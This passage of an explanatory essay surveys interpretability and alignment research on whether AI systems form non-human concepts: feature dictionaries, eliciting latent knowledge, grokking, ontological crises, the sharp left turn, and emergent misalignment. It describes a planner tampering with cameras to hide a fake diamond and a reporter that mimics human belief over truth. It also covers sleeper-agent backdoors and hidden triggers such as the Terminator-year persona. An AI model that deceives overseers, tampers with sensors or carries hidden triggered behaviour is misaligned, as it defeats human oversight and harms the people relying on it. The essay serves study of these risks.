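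Absorption can also be a sign that the model's concepts aren't arranged as people expect. In one small dictionary, the main feature for *s* missed 682 test tokens that start with *s*. On 306 of them, a single other feature fired instead. That feature also fires on *estanding* and *isStatic*, and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with *s*. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it represents the letters *st* anywhere in a token rather than only at the start, a concept that overlaps with "starts with *s*" but isn't part of it.

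Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can also change its dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to remain, but rare ones vary, which is a problem for researchers looking for unfamiliar concepts. *Methodological disaster zone*, a blog post from Stanford, also cites the finding that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and controlling concepts.

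### Labels in human words

A description can seem to fit a feature and still hide how the feature differs from the human concept. Zhang and colleagues showed a language model 30 tokens on which a feature fired and 30 on which it didn't, asked for a rule of at most 20 words, and tested the rule on other tokens. One rule for the letter *b* had an F1 score of 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample had a fixed number of tokens of each kind instead of their true proportions, which makes broad rules look better than they are.

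The letter features also tended to fire when the letter came second, and none of the rules captured this. The features seem to mean roughly "this letter is near the start". That concept is easy to understand, but the rules missed it because the more familiar one, "starts with *b*", was so similar. The same thing happened with the image classifier's "animal" property, which also responded to cages.

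A feature can also look like a meaningless mixture only because people have no word for what its inputs share. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's argument that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things actually detect one coherent pattern. People have to notice such a pattern before they can coin a word for it.

Labelling features one at a time can miss concepts that appear only in combination. One feature in Gemma fires on forms of *add*, and another on verbs for arranging and sorting. They fire together on verbs that mean adding, inserting or removing something, which neither label would suggest. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features that often fire together, and a short rule described the overlap well in 31% of them. For six pairs, the language model used to describe the overlaps found no pattern. The test doesn't show whether those overlaps are noise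 or concepts that people lack.

### There and back again

Zhang and colleagues also mapped 1,628 human concepts into each of 36 autoencoders. For each concept, they found the most specific feature that fires on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They then mapped that feature back to the smallest human concept that contains at least 70% of the feature's tokens. If the autoencoder's features were organised like the human concepts, this process would usually lead back to the original concept.

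In one autoencoder, for example, the best feature for tokens that start with *wa* was the feature for *w*. Of that feature's tokens, 83% contain a *w* but only 52% start with one, so the concept that best matches the feature is a broader one, such as "contains a *w*". Across all the autoencoders, matching a concept to its best feature and then matching that feature back to a concept returned the original concept in only about 180 of 58,608 attempts (0.3%).

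This figure shows that a human concept on the list rarely had its own feature, not that the language model lacked the concept. A probe could read the first letter from the same activity with 96% accuracy, yet letters completed the round trip only 6% of the time. The list was also an odd sample of human concepts, since 1,101 of its entries were three-letter word beginnings such as *str*.

The dictionaries rearranged some of these concepts as well as blurring them. For example, the feature for weekdays often wasn't contained in the feature for time. This kind of mismatch occurred in 60% of comparisons between a word list and the larger group it belonged to, but in only 13% when the researchers replaced the list with random words from the same group.

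Although the human hierarchy is mostly missing from the autoencoder, some of the autoencoder's own hierarchy makes sense in human terms. For example, the features for *Reuters* and *CNN* both fall under a feature for news media. Among pairs whose broader feature fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% had this kind of relationship, where one description names a type of the other.

The 70% comes from only 40 pairs, the tidiest part of the hierarchy. When the broader feature fired on more than 10% of tokens, the figure was 3%. The 70% also can't be compared directly with the 0.3%, because the language model could describe a feature in any words, whereas a human concept had to match an existing feature. Both numbers come from counting which tokens activate which features, so neither shows whether Gemma uses those features.

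### Is the diamond still there?

People usually want to ask a system about the world rather than about its features. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras instead of producing a good outcome. The model might contain information about the tampering, but people would need a way to extract it.

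*core assumptions of elk* quotes an example in which an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. A complicated plan might stop a thief, or it might end with a convincing fake on the pedestal, and the cameras would show the same thing either way. The AI's internal model could distinguish the two cases without having any variable for "diamond", perhaps because it tracks matter and light quite differently. Answering "Is the diamond still there?" honestly then requires translating the machine's terms into human ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes learning this translation as the core difficulty and notes that it is closely related to ontology identification.

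Researchers could try to train a *reporter*, a network that answers questions by reading the model's activity. The reporter might be a direct translator, which works out whether the diamond is there, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. Suppose that people label 10,000 recordings and a fake fools them in 20. The human simulator would agree with all 10,000 labels and the direct translator with only 9,980, so training would favour the simulator. If the researchers removed every recording that might fool someone, both reporters would agree with all the remaining labels, so the labels could not be used to favour the direct translator.

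A probe for "the diamond is there" has the same weakness, because its labels also come from people. Activation verbalisers, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, share this weakness. Barez and colleagues report that existing verbalisers often reconstruct the text the other model was reading and guess the answer from that. The answer can sound right without revealing anything about how the other model understood the text.

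The essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* extends the problem to ordinary language models. People decide whether something is a tree by a process that a good enough fake can fool. A model that predicts human text has to learn that process, including its mistakes, but gains little from learning which things really are trees. Asking the model a clear question doesn't help much. The essay compares the model to a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule. The person may understand the question perfectly and still be unable to find the tree in the simulation.

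The essay offers some hope that concepts such as "tree" may be useful to many kinds of mind. If "the diamond is there" were such a concept (a "natural latent"), the honest translation might be easy to learn. But the essay predicts that a model's concepts will move further from human ones as it becomes more capable. One commenter suggests that the fallible human concept may be good enough for a system that doesn't push its goals to extremes, and the author finds this plausible.

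### Could people understand everything that matters?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The weak form is that people can understand most of what is important in the behaviour of networks that have learned to generalise, and the strong form is that they can understand all of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some limit of "explanatory complexity", which they leave for others to define. To reach this understanding, people may need plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory.

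They also use "alien concept" more narrowly than most of the literature, to mean a machine concept that nobody could ever translate into terms people understand. Adding numbers on a clock face is a non-human method, but it isn't alien in this sense.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of explanation suggests why the principle might be true, though they don't argue that it is. A network can generalise only if its training data contains regularities, and regularities allow a shorter description of the data. Understanding something also involves finding a shorter description of it. But they concede that a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original, so a network could capture a regularity in a form that people can't follow.

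Interpretability has had mixed results so far. Researchers have explained the networks that add and multiply on a circle, and grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero. But about half of the small networks trained to combine shuffles still lack a good explanation. Barez and colleagues say that any simple causal account of a large network leaves something out, and that nobody knows how much the omission matters.

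Failure to understand a network is weak evidence against the principle, because the tools might be inadequate. Stronger evidence would be a mechanism that clearly controls a network's behaviour and keeps working in new conditions, but that skilled people with good tools still can't understand. Its success in new conditions would make it less likely to be just a jumble of shortcuts. One such case would be strong evidence against the strong form of the principle, but the weak form would be wrong only if such cases were common. A proof that any accurate explanation must be too long for a person to follow would be more conclusive.

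The doubters would have to reconsider if people could explain most of what a highly capable model does and use those explanations to predict its behaviour in untested situations. The explanations would also have to match the model's intermediate steps, which Claude's account of carrying the one did not. Researchers could sooner test the prediction, from the essay on human abstractions, that the gap should widen as models improve. If newer models were as easy to explain as older ones, that would count against the prediction.

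Even the strong principle wouldn't solve the vault problem. It implies that a good explanation exists, but training could still produce a reporter whose answers match what people would have believed anyway.

### Where practice stands

According to Barez and colleagues, interpretability methods as of November 2026 explain only a fraction of what models do, and the most detailed methods are too resource-intensive for the largest models. They give the example of a safety team that examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception and concludes that the model is safer. A feature with an innocent label could still contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined and report that they found no mechanism for deception in that part, rather than that none exists.

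It is also unclear how much the tools add to ordinary testing. AI agents built to investigate other models have not clearly done better with current tools for reading internal activity than by experimenting with prompts. Barez and colleagues say it is largely untested whether understanding a model's internals makes it safer, and they recommend interpretability as one safeguard among several.

Simple probes have had some success. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. Their probes could detect when a model was about to misbehave, even though the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But researchers had planted the behaviour, so they knew there was something to find and could describe it in ordinary words.

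## Could non-human abstractions cause sudden changes in capability or behaviour?

Sleeper agents change their behaviour abruptly because researchers trained them to. An unplanned change, such as one caused by a network reorganising its concepts, would be harder to prepare for. It might affect what a system can do, how it applies a goal or rule to new cases, or how well people can understand its internal workings. One of these can change without the others. For example, a model might become much better at mathematics and still follow the same rules, or start misapplying a rule without any change in its abilities.

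### Sudden learning from gradual causes

Grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones, is the best-studied example of a sudden gain in ability. Kelleher (2026) notes in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* that accuracy on new examples stays near chance for a long time and then sometimes rises abruptly.

The network that adds numbers on several clocks learned in this way. Once Nanda and colleagues knew its method, they measured how much it had relied on the clocks at each point in training. It spent roughly the first 1,400 passes through its data memorising the examples. The clocks formed gradually over the next 8,000 passes, but performance on new sums hardly changed because the memorised answers still interfered. The network then shed the memorised answers, and its performance on new sums improved sharply. The new method had been forming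 long before tests of the network's answers could have revealed it.

The gradual internal change is reassuring in one way, because it gives some warning. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) mentions attempts to predict grokking early from "Fourier spectral signatures", telltale frequencies in measurements taken during training. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure inside the network only because they had already worked out the method the trained network used. Nobody would know what to measure for an unfamiliar concept.

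Research on grokking is consistent with the idea that a new abstraction can cause a jump in ability. According to *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), the prominent explanation of grokking is that the network at first behaves like a simple linear model and learns useful features only after a delay. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking in many kinds of model and data, and concluded that it is more dramatic when a task depends more on learning a good representation.

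Grokking can also happen without any new abstraction. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights and can't learn new features. Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the right answer is always *x*₁. Its only training example has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. Training soon brings *w*₁ close to 1, so the model fits its example. If *w*₂ started at 10, fitting the example doesn't change it, because *x*₂ = 0. Only the penalty shrinks it, by perhaps 0.1% per step.

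On a new example with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the model's error starts at about 10 and takes about 4,600 steps to shrink to 0.1. Throughout training, *w*₂ shrinks steadily and the model has the same two inputs. But if we count a prediction as right only when it is within 0.1 of the answer, the model seems to learn all at once.

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) emphasise a different cause in *Grokking Explained*. They produced grokking by giving a network few training examples of some sub-categories, so that the mix of sub-categories differed between the training and test data. They conclude that this mismatch is a key factor, and that a small sample isn't the cause in itself. Each explanation could be right about different cases. The clocks are strong evidence that grokking *can* involve a new and unfamiliar method, but a sudden improvement alone doesn't show that a network has learned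 one.

*When Data Falls Short* describes "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability after further training on too little data.

### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

Large language models once seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly as developers made them bigger. Smaller models failed almost completely at a task, such as arithmetic with several digits, and larger ones did well. Researchers called these emergent abilities. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten digits, that a model is equally likely to get each one right, and that it gets credit only if all ten are correct:

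| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column but appears to improve suddenly in the right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. When they rescored some of the same answers more finely, the jumps mostly disappeared. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

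Their argument doesn't rule out real jumps. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their general ability to predict text passes a threshold, even with scores that give partial credit. An all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. But the dispute is about the shape of a curve of test results, and a new concept could leave that curve smooth if it helps with only a few questions. Many small improvements to familiar concepts could also produce a sharp rise.

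### A faster fall in pretraining loss

Newer evidence uses a score that doesn't depend on right and wrong answers. Developers train a language model to predict text before they train it to follow requests, and the usual measure of how well it predicts is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model, given the first three words, assigns probability *p* to "chocolate", the loss for that word is −ln *p*. The pretraining loss is the average over every token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and 0.5 gives 0.69, so lower is better.

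In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. The geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the correct tokens rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

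The acceleration is probably real, though there are some doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. That change might have made earlier progress look slower than it was, but it came too early to explain a fall in 2026. Another objection is that a test on code overstates the progress of newer models because they train on more code. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this kind of objection on 19 openly available models and found much the same results for code, web pages and other text.

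The sharp bend also has ordinary explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had to train larger models. The user doesn't claim to know this is what happened, but calls it the explanation to beat. That seems right, because each step is routine and together they would produce such a bend.

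Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do, because it doesn't reflect later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Among the open models, Ivanov estimates that capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the open-model frontier.

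Capability and pretraining loss also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat in that period. When the loss later began to fall quickly, two broad capability indices stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

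*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as a simple but hard-to-interpret process that produces much of the intelligence other methods harness. Better concepts could well be part of the recent improvement. But the loss is an average over every token, so it would also fall if a model had memorised more programming conventions. Even if a new abstraction did lower the loss, the drop doesn't show whether that abstraction matches a human concept. To show that a new abstraction was responsible, researchers would have to find it in a newer model and show that removing it undid much of the gain, as Nanda and colleagues did with the five clock speeds.

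### When a goal outlives its model

A system's behaviour could change even if its abilities didn't, because it might replace the model of the world in which its goal is defined. For example, the safety rule about human beings would have nothing to apply to once a system dropped the category "human being". De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things and properties a mind uses to model the world.

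In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Most people would say it should go to the new right end, but the original goal assigned values to only four places.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each new place into the old ones and carry the values across:

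value of a new place = Σ (probability that it counts as old place *i*) × (value of old place *i*)

A computer searches for a two-way translation between the old and new models that preserves predictions as well as possible. If the agent translates its position into the old model, takes a step there and translates back, it should end up roughly where the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the agent sees. In the best of ten runs, the new ends matched the old ends, and the new second and fourth places matched the old second and third. The new middle place matched the old second place with a probability of about 0.5 and the old third place otherwise. The new right end therefore has a value of 1 and every other new place has a value of 0, as intuition suggests.

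The translation works less well for other goals. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second place, the new second place would have a value of 1 and the new middle place a value of about 0.5, so the agent would give some value to standing somewhere its designers had never considered. The ends are easy to translate because the agent can see them and they behave differently from the places between them, which look alike.

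De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. One alternative is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which don't change when the ontology does. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, not the readings, and an agent might manipulate the readings, as a planner could tamper with the cameras that watch a diamond.

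How often we should expect a crisis may depend on which concepts an agent's goals refer to. De Blanc also imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. When quantum physics replaces the agent's classical model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. But temperature survived that change in human physics. It is a natural latent, so any new theory that explains how the parts of a gas are connected must still contain it. Goals that refer to natural latents should therefore be easier to carry over to a new model than goals that refer to chess pawns or legal persons.

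Current language models don't fit the example closely. No programmer wrote their goals as a table of values over states, and the models learn concepts and goals together. A goal might therefore shift along with the concepts it depends on, or it might stay attached to an outdated concept. De Blanc's argument shows that a change of ontology can leave a goal undefined, but not what a trained network would do next.

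### The sharp left turn

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2022 that a sudden gain in capability is likely to break a system's alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue the aims its developers intended. This scenario is called the *sharp left turn*. *What is the "sharp left turn"?* divides the argument into three claims that can be questioned separately.

Soares claims that capabilities will generalise to many domains, perhaps all at once. He has in mind something like the difference between people and chimpanzees. Evolution never selected people for building rockets, but the general abilities that had helped their ancestors survive also let them build rockets. Leading models have already become competent at a wide range of tasks, including the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, which supports broad generalisation but not necessarily a sudden jump.

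Soares also argues that alignment methods that worked before will fail during the transition, because experience corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals. An engineer with a mistaken theory of bridges will see bridges fall down, but a system with a slightly wrong goal can pursue it very competently without seeing any such sign of error. Evolution is again the example, since people understand how reproduction works and still use contraception.

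Finally, the argument assumes that people won't be able to correct the system in time. This depends on how fast the change happens, whether anyone notices it, and how much the system can do without permission, so it is at least partly up to developers.

The analogy with evolution has drawn the most criticism. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that humanity's jump in capability happened for reasons specific to evolution. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* explains that through most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Human culture let each generation keep what the last one had learned, which recovered an enormous amount of learning that would previously have been lost. AI training is more like one continuous lifetime, so there is no comparable loss for a simple trick to recover.

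This is a strong objection to using human history as evidence of a coming jump. It is weaker for AI agents that learn during long tasks, since much of what they discover may be lost when the task ends, and a good way of saving it could bring a rapid gain. The objection also doesn't rule out a jump for some other reason.

Steven Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, but he also sets out the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One argument for this view is that recognising a good outcome is often easier than bringing one about. For example, a person who can't cook can still tell whether a meal is good. Byrnes suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. People can keep correcting a system they watch closely, but not one that learns and acts by itself for a long time. *A Lens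 on the Sharp Left Turn* describes Byrnes's version of the analogy, in which a designer sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years.

A sharp left turn could happen in a system that used only familiar concepts, and none of the three claims mentions non-human abstractions. But unfamiliar concepts would make two of the claims more plausible, because a rule that developers had taught in human terms might no longer clearly apply, and people would find it harder to understand what had gone wrong.

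### Training that spreads too far

Researchers can already study how training on one thing affects behaviour elsewhere, without waiting for a sharp left turn. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models a little extra training on a narrow topic, then asked them about other things. After one model learned to use outdated names for bird species, it answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

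In another experiment, researchers trained a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each fact, such as a fondness for Wagner's music, was harmless and didn't identify Hitler by itself. The model took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

They also trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model switched to that film's murderous version. The training data had never paired that year with that behaviour, so a search for a suspicious trigger would have found nothing.

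These results extend a finding that Betley's team published in February 2025. They had trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have reproduced this effect, known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found it in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion weights. In those models, the behaviour and the weights both changed abruptly at about the same point partway through the extra training. Researchers at OpenAI found features inside a model that corresponded to undesirable personas, and could strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour by adjusting them.

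This is the best evidence that behaviour can change suddenly and broadly when a network applies a different concept, but the concepts seem to be human ones. "A speaker from the 19th century" is easy to understand once somebody has thought of it. As in the problem of green and grue, the training examples fitted two concepts, one about the names of birds and one about the speaker, and the model generalised from the one its trainers hadn't intended. If familiar concepts can surprise researchers this much, unfamiliar ones presumably could too, and the cause would be harder to guess afterwards.

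### Will networks become easier or harder to read?

People might also lose their understanding of a system as it improves. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) presents a conjecture by Olah, an interpretability researcher, as a curve of how readable models are at each level of strength. On this curve, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts become clearer as models approach human ability, and beyond that they stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

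The dip is only partly consistent with later evidence. Superposition does make small networks hard to interpret. But the skull network that Kumar and colleagues trained didn't form clear concepts, even though its evolved counterpart showed that it had the capacity for them. So how a network learns must matter as well as its size.

Olah's evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. In a comment on Hubinger's essay, the researcher Daniel Filan called this weak evidence, because a network's concepts can seem close to human ones while nobody knows how the network computes them. Images made to activate a single neuron as strongly as possible also often look bizarre. Filan added that a concept that is easy to understand may still be hard to find, just as neuroscientists can't read many simple human concepts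 from the wiring of a brain.

More recent studies give mixed support for this rise. Burgert and colleagues found that the better-trained image networks they tested were more like people. But Shani and colleagues found that size made little difference to the categories in the language models they tested, and Studdiford and colleagues found some weaker models more human-like than GPT-5.4. These studies test Olah's conjecture only indirectly, because they measured similarity to people rather than clarity, and a model's concepts could become clearer without becoming more human-like.

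The evidence for the final descent consists of individual cases. Asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would fall on the curve, Olah speculated that it must have abstractions that human players lack, but that people might still understand them with effort. Olah expected such concepts to be "extremely useful if you can internalize them" but to take more and more work to learn. The AlphaZero chess plans that grandmasters studied fit this description well, as does the strange code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

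KataGo fits the curve less well, because its faulty concept of a safe group looks more like the muddled concepts of the dip than a crisp alien one. A single measure of strength may be too simple, since one system can be above human level in most positions and below it in a few. None of these studies follows a single family of models from well below human ability to well above it, which a proper test of the curve would require. The strongest models would be the hardest to include in such a test because of the resources that the most detailed interpretability methods need.

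Developers could suddenly lose their understanding of models even if Olah's curve is smooth. Its horizontal axis is model strength, so a developer whose models improved quickly could pass the peak between one release and the next. Hubinger thinks the descent might not happen if the overseer is a person with AI assistance, because the overseer's ability could grow with the model's. But the AI assistant would have to translate the alien concepts accurately, which raises the same problem as training an honest reporter for the diamond vault.
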